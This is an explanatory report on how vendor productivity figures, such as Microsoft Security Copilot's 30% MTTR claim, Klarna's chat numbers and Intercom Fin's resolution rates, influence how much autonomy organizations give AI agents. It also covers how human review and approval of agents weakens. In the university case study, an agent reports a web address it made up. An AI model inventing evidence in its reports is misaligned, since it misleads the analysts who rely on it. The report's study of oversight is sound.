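# How vendor-reported productivity metrics shape organizations' tolerance for agent autonomy

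## Productivity figures, agent autonomy and the arithmetic of rare losses

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as changing files, closing support tickets or issuing refunds, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text for a person to use. Companies that sell agents advertise them with performance figures such as shorter response times, higher resolution rates and hours saved per employee. Such a figure is a vendor-reported metric if the seller produced it, paid for it or selected it.

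An organization that buys an agent has to decide whether it is worth the price and what it may do without a person's prior approval. Productivity figures are relevant to both decisions, because an agent that waits for approval at every step saves less time than one that doesn't.

Speed is the main reason organizations give for using agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked practitioners with agents in production or pilot use why they had built them. Of the 66 who answered, 80% named higher productivity, 72% named fewer hours of human work and 12% named lower risk. Part of the gap arises because a team can time a task with and without the agent in an afternoon, but needs a long period of validation to detect a fall in risk. The percentages are rough because the sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks.

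HFS Research's *Autonomy requires trust in AI*, a 2026 survey of 545 senior executives run with the services company Genpact, supports the same conclusion. When asked which metrics they prioritize when defining the return on agents, 32% of the executives chose cost savings or reduced manual effort and 14% chose accuracy or quality. None of the published answers concerned the cost of failures, so the survey doesn't show how many executives track it.

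### What it means to grant autonomy

Autonomy is the range of actions an agent may take without a person approving them first. For example, an agent that handles refunds only suggests them at the lowest setting, and an employee issues them. At the next setting, the agent prepares each refund and issues it once an employee approves. At the highest setting, it issues the refund and then reports it in a log, which employees may not read.

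*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations that uses almost the same scale, with levels named assist, approve and autopilot. At the default level, approve, the agent can read logs and edit files inside the user's own project without asking, but it has to ask before riskier changes elsewhere and before every submission of a computing job. Permissions like these apply to kinds of action, and one agent can hold several at once.

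Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a finer scale with five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. They also separate autonomy from the tools an agent holds, since an agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised all day and do little harm. If they are right, a good productivity figure is evidence of an agent's capability but does not settle how much autonomy it should have.

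*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 products, places chat assistants at the lower levels of the five-step scale but notes that autonomy can vary substantially within a single product, so a product's name alone is not enough to determine its level of autonomy.

An agent's actual autonomy can also exceed its written setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve whatever appears on the screen, the agent in practice has the next level of autonomy up. As a remedy, it proposes tracking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted by testers, who will block them before they take effect.

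Senior executives usually make the final decision on major AI investments. According to Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), which is based on interviews with 306 senior leaders, the chief executive has the final say at 40% of organizations and the head of IT at 23%. About 48% had a chief AI officer, but only 4% named that officer as the final decision-maker.

The employees who use an agent often set its permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depended on the scope and risk of the task, and that how closely they then watched the agent also depended on time and fatigue. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users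 with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The executive who read the sales figures and the employee who switched off the approval prompts may never have discussed how much autonomy the agent should have, and many firms have no rule requiring them to. Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report found that about 80% of surveyed organizations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear boundaries on which decisions need human approval.

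### How to read a headline figure

Most advertised figures are of a few kinds. Response time is the time from the arrival of a request or alert to the first reply or action. Mean time to resolution (MTTR) is the average time from a stated starting point until a person or system marks the case as closed. Resolution rate is the share of customer conversations that count as settled by the agent under the vendor's rules. Hours saved is usually an estimate of the minutes saved per task, multiplied by the number of tasks. Output per worker is the number of items finished, such as tickets closed per employee per week.

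A buyer needs to know when the clock starts and stops for any time figure. In a security team, it might start when the software raises an alert or when an analyst opens it, and hours can pass in between. A ticket that closes at noon may reopen the next morning. If an employee spends five minutes checking the agent's work after the clock has stopped, the figure excludes those minutes even though the employer still pays for them.

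Excluding tickets can change an average more than changing how they are timed. Suppose nine tickets take ten minutes each and a tenth takes ten hours. The mean is 69 minutes. If the tenth is excluded as "complex", the mean drops to ten minutes, though nobody has worked any faster. Such averages are unreliable even when no tickets are excluded. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report from Google, Davidovič used repeated random simulation to test mean time to recovery, a close relative of MTTR, and judged it poorly suited to decisions about production incidents. The uses he considered include evaluating a product purchase.

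The choice of comparison can also distort a productivity figure. A before-and-after figure includes the effects of everything else that changed in the same months, such as new staff or a quieter season. Comparing users with non-users introduces a selection effect, because keen employees try new tools first and may have been quicker to begin with. Randomly assigning the tool avoids this bias, but it takes more work than a customer survey.

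In a commissioned study, the vendor pays an outside firm to do the measuring. The firm may measure carefully and still get a flattering result if the vendor supplied the list of customers to interview.

Some productivity figures report users' opinions. Microsoft advertised Copilot with the claim that 67%, 70% and 75% of users said they were more productive after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks, respectively. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, reviewed the claim and found that the study demonstrated a perception of productivity and was not a good fit for an objective claim, according to BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025).

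A figure can pass all of these checks and still be an average over ordinary days. Such an average differs from reliability, which is how consistently and safely an agent performs over repeated runs and under changed conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that average task success is the least informative measure of reliability because it hides how severe the failures were and whether they clustered. They measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and note that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic.

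### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company buys an agent that does 100,000 tasks a year and saves six minutes of an employee's time on each. At $40 an hour, six minutes is worth $4, so the agent saves $400,000 a year. On each task, it also has a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake that costs $5 million, such as destroying customer records.

The expected loss is the probability of the failure multiplied by its cost:

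1/1,000,000 × $5,000,000 = $5 per task

The agent therefore saves $4 and loses $5 on an average task. The company is $100,000 a year worse off on average, before vendor fees.

A company will rarely learn this from experience. If each task independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of getting through n tasks without a failure is 0.999999 to the power n, which is very nearly e^(−n/1,000,000). That is e^(−0.01), or about 99%, for a trial of 10,000 tasks, and e^(−0.1), or about 90%, for a year of 100,000 tasks. At that yearly volume, a company would have roughly an even chance of going seven years without a failure.

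If 100 companies buy this agent, after a year about 90 of them will have saved $400,000 each and seen nothing go wrong. On average, the group will have ten failures, costing $50 million against total savings of $40 million. The vendor could fill its website with accurate figures from satisfied customers among the 90.

The purchase breaks even when the expected loss equals the saving. Writing p for the chance of failure per task:

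p × $5,000,000 = $4, so p = 0.0000008, or 1 in 1.25 million

In general the break-even probability is the saving per task divided by the cost of the failure. The same agent looks like this at other failure rates:

| Chance of failure per task | Expected loss per task | Net result per task | Trials of 10,000 tasks with no failure | First years with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $50.00 | −$46.00 | 90% | 37% |
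| 1 in 1 million | $5.00 | −$1.00 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 1.25 million | $4.00 | $0.00 | 99% | 92% |
| 1 in 10 million | $0.50 | +$3.50 | 99.9% | 99% |

A trial can measure the $4 saving precisely. If the minutes saved per task have a standard deviation of ten minutes, the average over 10,000 tasks has a standard error of six seconds. But the same trial hardly separates the top row from the bottom one and gives the buyer almost no information about the $5, because putting a useful limit on so small a probability takes far more tasks than a normal trial contains.

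Real failures vary in size, so the $5 million represents an average that a few enormous losses could dominate. If such a loss would bankrupt a small company, the company also has reason to refuse the agent even when the odds are somewhat better than break-even.

Failures also may not be independent. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) fitted two kinds of statistical model to records of agents at work. One ignored earlier errors, and in the other each error temporarily raised the rate of further errors. The second kind predicted unseen errors better on both of their data sets. This is weak evidence about disasters, because the errors were everyday ones such as a wrong file path and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. But if disasters do cluster, the same average number of them falls on fewer buyers, so the share of buyers with a clean first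 year rises further above 90%.

Organizations that buy agents on the basis of productivity figures may give too little weight to rare failures that cause very large losses. Records from security teams, customer service and software engineering can help test this by showing what the advertised figures measured, how much autonomy organizations then granted and what they lost when something broke. Experiments on how people judge rare events are also relevant.

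### The cost of too much approval

The opposite mistake is possible too. Approval costs money, and an organization can easily buy too much of it.

Suppose an employee in the invented example reviews every task before the agent acts, which takes three minutes and costs $2. If the reviewer catches every catastrophic mistake, the company clears $2 a task and the purchase makes sense after all. If the reviewer catches half, the remaining expected loss is $2.50 and the company loses 50 cents a task. Reviewers have to catch at least 60% for the company to break even, which is why approving tasks without reading them is expensive. But if the chance of failure is one in ten million, the expected loss without review is only 50 cents a task, and the company wastes at least $150,000 a year by spending $2 a task to avoid it.

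*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the trade-off into a formula for the cost per action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β is how much errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when h is smaller. If errors do spread and h is below c, the best share can lie in between, at a = (c − h)/(2βh). With review at $2, expected harm at $1 and β at 1.5, the best share is one third. The formula is a conceptual model that nobody has fitted to data, and using it requires knowing h, which is the hardest of these quantities to estimate from a trial.

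Anthropic argues that agents get less autonomy than they can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Anthropic sells the agent and used its own model to classify the actions. That 0.8% also amounts to about 8,000 actions, and the percentage gives little indication of how serious the worst of them were.

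Survey results differ on how much autonomy organizations grant. In the HFS Research survey, only 22% of enterprises were comfortable with agents acting on their own, either within one domain or broadly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which more than half said their teams' AI could act without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. Some of the difference arises because the first two results measure comfort or hesitation, while the survey of 3,600 asked about practice and counted older kinds of automation along with agents.

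It is also unclear whether organizations are giving agents more autonomy or less. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a decline. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Both groups were small and self-selected, so one month's drop is weak evidence of a trend. The August respondents did have a reason for caution, since 61% of those whose organizations test before release had seen an AI agent or feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers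 within the past year.

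## Response times in security operations: Microsoft Security Copilot

A security operations team watches an organization's computers, accounts and email for signs of attack. Its software raises alerts for suspicious activity, such as a sign-in from an unusual country, and groups related alerts into an incident. An analyst gathers evidence from logs and other tools and decides whether the activity is an attack. If it is, the analyst responds, for example by disabling an account, before closing the incident. Otherwise, the analyst just closes it. A closed incident means only that someone decided no more work was needed, and that decision can be wrong.

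Microsoft Security Copilot is a set of AI tools for security operations teams. It began as an assistant that summarizes incidents and answers questions, and since 2025 it has also included agents. On its product page, Microsoft advertises a "30% reduction" in mean time to resolution for customers. Rivals such as CrowdStrike also advertise speed.

### The study behind the 30% figure

Three Microsoft researchers published the figure in November 2024 in a study of working security teams. They matched 89 organizations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 that had not, and compared how quickly the two groups closed 95,522 incidents.

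Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same months. Suppose adopters go from 60 minutes per incident to 40, while non-adopters go from 60 to 50. The researchers worked with the logarithm of time, so the estimate for these invented numbers would be:

ln(40/60) − ln(50/60) = ln(0.8), a reduction of 20%

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a quiet season, but not something that changed only for adopters, such as extra analysts hired in the same month.

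Adopters were about 3% slower in their first month, 13% faster in the second and 30% faster in the third. Only the third estimate was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If adoption made no difference, three separate tests at that threshold would carry up to a 14% chance of at least one false positive. The steady improvement fits a team learning a new tool, which supports the estimate, but it would also fit organizations that were getting faster for other reasons.

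Averaging logarithms also gives long incidents less weight than an ordinary average does. If one incident drops from ten minutes to five and another stays at ten hours, the average on the logarithmic scale falls by 29%, but the ordinary mean falls by less than 1%. A customer who expects 30% fewer hours of work could be disappointed even if the estimate is right.

This study measured time from when an analyst opened an incident, so it excluded any time the incident spent waiting in the queue. The researchers also dropped incidents that took more than 12 hours. A limit can be justified because an incident left open overnight may just be waiting for the next shift, but difficult investigations also take a long time. When the researchers raised the limit to two days, the estimate stayed similar and the p-value rose from 0.049 to 0.064. The two p-values provide nearly the same strength of evidence,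 and neither is strong.

The researchers called the result an association and warned that unobserved differences between adopters and non-adopters prevented a causal conclusion.

Even a perfect estimate of closing time would not measure whether analysts closed incidents correctly or how much damage missed attacks caused. An analyst who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and closes it in two minutes improves the average, whereas spending three hours uncovering the attack would worsen it.

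A follow-up study from Microsoft in 2025 came closer to measuring quality. It found that incidents were 68% less likely to be reopened. Microsoft's late-2025 e-book *Security Copilot* presents this as teams "getting it right the first time". But a team reopens an incident only if someone notices the mistake, and successful attackers try to prevent that.

The e-book keeps the detail that the 30% applies three months after adoption, but adds that the improvement "minimizes adversary dwell time", the time an attacker spends inside a system before discovery or removal. The study didn't measure dwell time. It measured only from when an analyst opened the incident, and the attacker might have been inside for weeks by then. The product page leaves out the three months and doesn't indicate that the result is an association.

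### How Forrester calculates a return on investment

A 2026 summary that Microsoft commissioned from Forrester, a research and consulting firm, reports a much larger figure, a 60% to 70% reduction in MTTR at a professional services firm with 50,000 employees. Here MTTR stands for mean time to respond, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%. Forrester based its account of Security Copilot mainly on interviews with two people whose names Microsoft supplied, an associate director at the professional services firm and a security manager at a government organization.

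Forrester discloses all of this. It also states that it makes no assumptions about the return other organizations will get and advises readers to use their own estimates. The 124% return on investment near the end of the summary applies to Microsoft's whole range of security products, not to Security Copilot alone.

Forrester's *New Technology* (2024), an earlier commissioned study of Security Copilot alone, shows how the firm's Total Economic Impact method works. Forrester interviewed four customers whose names Microsoft supplied and surveyed 307 decision-makers through an outside survey company. It then invented a typical customer with $1 billion in revenue, 10,000 employees and a security team of 20, and estimated what the product would be worth to that customer over three years.

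Fewer security breaches made up the largest benefit. Forrester assumed a 69% chance of at least one breach a year and $3.2 million in breach costs. Survey respondents reported 17.4% fewer breaches on average after adopting the product. Multiplying the three gives the yearly benefit once the product is in full use:

0.69 × $3,200,000 × 0.174 ≈ $384,000

Forrester halved the reduction for the first year and discounted future savings at 10% a year, which gives a three-year total of about $780,000. It added $683,000 for staff efficiency and $171,000 for lower spending on outside services, bringing the benefits to about $1.63 million, against costs of $504,000. The return on investment (benefits minus costs, divided by costs) is 224% in the middle scenario, 99% in the low scenario and 348% in the high scenario.

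Almost half of the benefit depends on the respondents' belief that they had fewer breaches. Without that portion, the return falls from 224% to about 69%. The respondents may be right, but no single company could reliably observe such a reduction. If 69% of companies have a breach in a given year without the product and 57% have one with it, a study would need to follow roughly 250 companies in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

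Unlike most productivity figures, Forrester's calculation puts a monetary value on rare losses, but only those the product might prevent. It counts usage fees and staff training as costs and leaves out attacks that a team misses because the AI misjudged them.

Survey respondents also reported an average reduction in mean time to respond of 12.3%, much smaller than the 60% to 70% from the 2026 interview. A buyer who sees only the higher figure learns about one customer. The survey average comes from hundreds, though both figures rely on what people reported about their own teams.

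### A trial that also measured accuracy

Bono and Xu, two of the researchers behind the 30% figure, had already run a better-controlled test. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), they recruited freelancers with varying experience of IT administration and randomly gave half of them access to Copilot. The 181 who finished satisfactorily worked in a simulated small organization, where they diagnosed failed sign-ins, explained device policies and looked for the causes of device faults.

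Assistant users averaged 6.97 points out of 11, about 35% more than the 5.18 averaged by those without it. The difference was largest on open-ended questions, where assistant users reported about two and a half times as many relevant facts. They still missed more than a third of the available points, which matters to anyone considering letting the software act on its own answers.

The researchers couldn't simply compare finishing times, because people who give up on a hard question finish early. They fitted a line to the control group's results to estimate how time rose with accuracy:

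T = α + βA

Here T is the time taken, A is the accuracy score, and α and β are the fitted values. Putting the assistant users' average score into the equation gives an estimate of 63 minutes for the control group to do equally well. Assistant users took 44 minutes, about 30% less. The match with the 30% from live operations is a coincidence, but the trial shows that the assistant can save time without lowering quality.

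Assistant users took 25% longer on multiple-choice questions, partly because they were waiting for the software. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers excluded the first of these questions, on which people seemed to be learning the tool. Users also overestimated the benefit. The average saving was about 18 minutes, but 42% of users thought they had saved more than 30. Bono and Xu cautioned that no laboratory can exactly reproduce live operations. Their test also had known correct answers and no attacker trying to hide them.

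### An agent that closes reports alone

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, which analysts then have to check. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent checks the reports first, closing those it judges harmless and leaving the rest open for an analyst. According to *Announcing Public Preview*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (cristinadagamah, 2025), more than 90% of reported emails at most organizations are false alarms, so the agent can close most reports without an analyst.

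*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the agent with 167 outside security analysts. Each judged 25 emails drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. One group worked unaided. A second saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had flagged listed first. The third saw the emails in the same order without knowing that an agent had chosen it. Bono then calculated what would have happened if analysts had read only the flagged emails and the agent had closed the others, as it does in the product.

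On that calculation, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of the gain came from skipping emails that the agent judged harmless, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations. A company that required a person to approve every closure would therefore lose most of the gain.

Microsoft's marketing simplifies these results:

| Advertised result | What Bono measured |
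|---|---|
| 6.5 times more malicious alerts | 6.5 times as many per minute of analyst time, but about 17% more in total |
| 77% more accurate verdicts | A 77% higher F1 score, assuming an agent that makes no mistakes, or 48% higher with a more realistic agent |
| 78% faster triage | No 78% result. Analysts who judged every email took 11% less time, which was not statistically significant |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged emails that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious emails that analysts flag. It gives missed attacks no extra weight, though they can do far more harm than false alarms. Most of the 77% came from fewer false alarms. The 78% may have been calculated as the time saved when analysts read only flagged emails, since the trial's average times imply a saving of roughly 75% to 85%.

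The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, but catching all 11 malicious ones is weak evidence of high recall. An agent with 76% recall would catch all 11 about one time in 20. In Microsoft's larger internal samples, precision and recall were both around 80%, and Bono used those values for the more realistic calculation.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a week and 119 are malicious, about the same share as in Microsoft's sample. With a recall of 80%, the agent would close about 24 phishing emails a week as harmless. Unaided analysts in the trial missed about 21% of malicious emails, so the agent is not obviously worse than a person. But analysts also make mistakes on the emails that the agent flags. With both kinds of error included, average recall was 70% with the agent and 79% without it. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono put the difference at four percentage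 points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the productivity gains involved no loss of protection. That conclusion is too strong, because Bono's example of an acceptable change was three points in either direction, and a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of four.

Bono planted errors to see how people respond to them. Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict on a phishing email missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for unaided analysts judging the same kind of email. Bono takes this as a reason to let the agent close such emails alone, because people who mostly agree with it add little. But the analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses, and nobody would catch any of them if the agent closed the emails automatically.

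As a rough estimate, analysts in the company with 1,000 reports would have to read about 881 emails that the agent judged harmless to catch 13 phishing emails. At 1.8 minutes each (the paper labels its times as seconds, but only minutes fit the task), this takes about 26 hours a week, or about two hours per catch. If an analyst costs $40 an hour, each catch costs about $80. If a successful phishing email can cause a loss of $3.2 million, the breach cost in Forrester's model, review pays for itself when more than one in 40,000 of the missed emails causes such a loss. The trial includes no estimate of that probability, and the analysts might have better uses for the 26 hours.

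Hiding the agent's verdict might make review more effective. Unaided analysts took longer per email but caught 83% of the emails used for the planted misses, which works out to slightly less time per catch. Their attention might fade when nearly every email is harmless, so a company would have to test this. It could start by giving analysts a small random sample of closed emails without the verdicts.

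### From phishing to other alerts

In the e-book, Microsoft says that studies from live operations and randomized trials show the value of "these agents", meaning its autonomous ones. The 30% study can't show this because it appeared in November 2024, before Microsoft introduced the phishing agent in March 2025. The adopters in that study had an assistant, and their analysts decided when to close an incident. Microsoft is therefore using some evidence about an assistant to sell agents, although it also has a trial of the phishing agent.

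Microsoft has since used that trial to promote more autonomy for the agent. Pinkston (2025) announced the agent's general release in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, claiming that it "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" but omitting "per analyst minute". In March 2026, cristinadagamah (2026) cited the same result in *Security Copilot in Defender* when Microsoft extended the agent to alerts about user accounts and cloud systems, a feature it still labels a preview. Some of these alerts concern accounts that attackers may already have taken over, where wrongly closing an alert could do more harm than leaving a phishing report unread. The trial contained only emails, so it gives little information about the agent's accuracy on the new alerts.

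An administrator chooses which types of alert the agent handles, gives it an identity with only the permissions it needs, and can pause it at any time. The agent records an explanation for each verdict, and an analyst can overrule the verdict. For email alerts, the analyst can also teach the agent to treat similar cases differently. When the agent finds a real phishing email, other software proposes remedies, but an analyst must approve them.

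The agent needs a person's approval for remedies but not for closing an alert. If it closes a real alert, the attacker keeps working and nobody has a reason to look at the alert again. The rule can seem cautious because closing an alert changes nothing on the company's systems and an analyst can reopen it later.

The agent's dashboard shows how many incidents it has handled, its average triage time and how much computing capacity it has used. Microsoft suggests using such data to "support decisions around scaling automation". The dashboard also counts true and false alarms, but these counts are based on the agent's own verdicts, so an attack the agent wrongly dismisses counts as a false alarm until someone corrects it. A company that extends the agent's autonomy based on these numbers would be relying on speed and volume, with no independent measure of missed attacks.

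The agent may still be an improvement on what a company did before. Microsoft's software already includes a rule that automatically closes reported phishing emails, and customers have to turn it off before the agent can work. Bono points out that some organizations may have found reviewing these reports too unproductive to justify using scarce analysts. If nobody was reading the reports, an agent that catches 80% of the malicious ones is a large gain.

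### How analysts at one university came to trust an agent

Security teams can use more than speed figures to decide how far to rely on an agent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of research with the security team of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an agent, the Companion, that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. It had read-only access to the university's systems. Analysts decided whether to use it and closed every ticket themselves.

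Other analysts got access for the last four months, but they used the Companion on only 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks. It presented its findings as text, and analysts couldn't tell a real database result from an invented one without repeating the search. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages the Companion had consulted. The investigations were no better, but analysts could now check them quickly. Use rose afterwards and reached 48% of tickets over the last four weeks.

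Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's instructions to match their own way of working. When they did, a median of 98% of its draft remained in the final report, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The difference may partly be a selection effect.

Analysts who trusted the Companion's evidence did not always trust its judgment. Across 108 tickets from six analysts, they kept at least part of the draft text on 91%, but agreed with the Companion's verdict on only 67% and kept its recommended action on 69%. Many of the disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. For example, the Companion repeatedly marked one kind of encrypted connection as uncertain, but analysts closed those tickets as harmless because students at the university routinely set up such connections.

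The analysts were cautious and caught at least one serious error. The Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and an analyst who asked where it had come from discovered that it was made up. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the number of errors the analysts missed is unknown.

The time savings are uncertain too. The three main users estimated that the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time, but the only baseline was their memory of how long tickets used to take. One of them had estimated that routine tickets took 8 minutes and complex ones 20 to 30. With the Companion, that user took a median of 21 minutes, though this included interruptions.

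By the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues think the analysts stayed careful partly because the tool was unofficial and they used it at their own risk. They don't know whether the analysts would stay careful if management formally approved the tool.

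## Resolution times and resolution rates in customer service: Klarna and Intercom

Customer service was one of the first areas where companies let AI deal with the public without an employee checking each message. Many requests are routine, such as a question about a late refund, and a wrong answer usually affects only one customer. The advertised figures are mostly resolution times and resolution rates, and both depend on a judgment that the customer's problem is resolved. Customer service software often infers this from the customer's silence, whereas in a security team an analyst usually makes the judgment.

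### Klarna's first month

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in installments, introduced a customer service assistant based on OpenAI's models in early 2024. After a month, Klarna published the results in a press release, which FF News reprinted as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, which Klarna said was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time human agents. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction scores were on par with those of human agents.

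Klarna was OpenAI's customer, so these metrics were not strictly vendor-reported. But they served as advertising for OpenAI's product, and Klarna had its own reasons to publish flattering numbers. Fortune (2024) wrote that the company expected a $40 million improvement from the assistant and was reportedly considering a stock market listing. The figures also reached other buyers. In *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Sequoia Capital, a venture capital investor in Klarna, wrote that every company it had talked to since the announcement wanted to know how to get "the Klarna customer support thing".

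The release didn't give the mix of easy and hard cases that the assistant and the human agents each handled, so the two times are difficult to compare. Suppose two-thirds of chats before the launch were easy and took human agents 5 minutes each, while the rest were hard and took 23, for an average of 11 minutes. If the assistant takes over all the easy chats and finishes each in 2 minutes, it saves 3 minutes per chat, but comparing its time with the old average makes the saving look like 9.

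Klarna's staffing estimate also suggests a smaller saving. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, 700 of them work 6.72 million minutes a month, or about 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. If each conversation had taken an agent 11 minutes, the assistant would have done the work of more than 2,600 people. Both of Klarna's numbers can be right if the 11 minutes included waiting, human agents handled several chats at once, or Klarna allowed for the assistant getting easier cases. Any of these would mean that the fall from 11 minutes to 2 overstates the labor saved.

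Klarna also did not give a starting level for repeat inquiries, so a 25% drop could mean that the share of customers who came back fell from 20% to 15%, or from 4% to 3%. The assistant had been live for only a month, so the count would have missed customers who discovered a wrong answer later, such as when their next bill arrived.

### Klarna's staffing after the announcement

Klarna had stopped most hiring outside engineering in late 2023, and Fortune linked this to the apparent success of its AI. The 700 figure was an estimate of workload, not a count of people Klarna had dismissed. Outside contractors employed many of its human agents. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told CNBC that Klarna's own workforce had shrunk by about 40%, partly because of AI and partly because the company had not replaced people who left.

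The same month, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organized customer service, and that the result was lower quality. Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again, first in a small pilot of remote workers on flexible hours, and promised that customers could always reach a person. Klarna rejected some news coverage's description of this as a retreat from AI and said that the assistant still handled about two-thirds of inquiries. In November 2025, it reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

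These statements are consistent, because an assistant can do more work while some customers get worse service. Those customers are most likely to be the ones with unusual problems, and there are too few of them to change an average much. The 2024 figures showed no sign of a quality problem. The later figures don't show whether Klarna fixed it, since 853 is another estimate of workload and could have risen because more customers wrote in.

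Klarna's experience is evidence that a company can grant AI agents autonomy based on a few good averages and later regret part of the decision. Quality declined gradually enough for management to notice and bring some people back, so the case isn't evidence of a rare catastrophic failure.

In November 2026, Klarna opened a waitlist for a different assistant, which customers use through WhatsApp and iMessage. In *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), Klarna promises that the assistant will find the best product and price and buy the item, with no payment due until delivery. An assistant that makes purchases can make mistakes that directly cost money, and a record of short customer service chats gives little indication of how often it will make them.

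### A study of human agents with an AI assistant

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond dealt with the mix of cases more carefully in *Generative AI at Work*. They studied a software company that gave an AI assistant to some of its support workers months before others. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could send, edit or ignore. The staggered rollout let the economists compare workers who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, in the same job and over the same period, so they did not have to compare a machine's easy cases with a person's hard ones.

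The 2023 version covered 5,179 support workers, according to the literature review in *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that access to the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by about 14%. The 2025 journal version puts the gain at 15%.

Gains varied widely around the average. With the assistant, novices and the least skilled workers resolved about a third more issues per hour, while the most experienced and skilled gained little. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. This is probably because the assistant had learned from the best workers' conversations and passed their methods on to everyone else, which would leave the best workers with little to learn. In the journal version, the most skilled workers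 became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The company provided technical support to other businesses. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, notes that such conversations are relatively long and complex. The gain might differ for short questions from shoppers. The experiment also found signs that AI can disrupt the workflows of top performers.

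The study is much stronger evidence than Klarna's figures, although its 14% gain looks small beside Klarna's fall in resolution time from 11 minutes to 2. The study's assistant also had less autonomy, and a person who reads every message still spends time on every conversation. The two kinds of saving don't simply add up. If a company gives its easy chats to an autonomous agent, employees are left with the hard ones, and a sensible manager would assign those to experienced people, who gained the least from an assistant.

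### How Fin counts a resolution

Intercom, a customer service software company, launched an AI agent called Fin in 2023 and later renamed itself after the agent. Salesforce completed its purchase of the company in September 2026 and advertised an average resolution rate of 76% for the agent (Salesforce, 2026). Intercom had reported an average of 67% in March.

Those rates depend on Intercom's rules for what counts. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a guide for Intercom's customers, explains them. For written conversations, they work like this:

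1. Fin has to give an actual answer. A greeting or a clarifying question doesn't count.
2. If the customer then replies with something like "ok thanks", Intercom records a confirmed resolution.
3. If the customer leaves without asking for more help, Intercom records an assumed resolution.
4. If the customer asks for a person, Fin passes the conversation to an employee and Intercom normally records no resolution.
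5. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the resolution and its charge, even if the month's bill has already gone out.

An assumed resolution can mean that the customer got the right answer and had no reason to say so, or that the customer gave up. Sher confirms that Intercom charges when a frustrated customer leaves after getting an answer, but not if Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to an employee.

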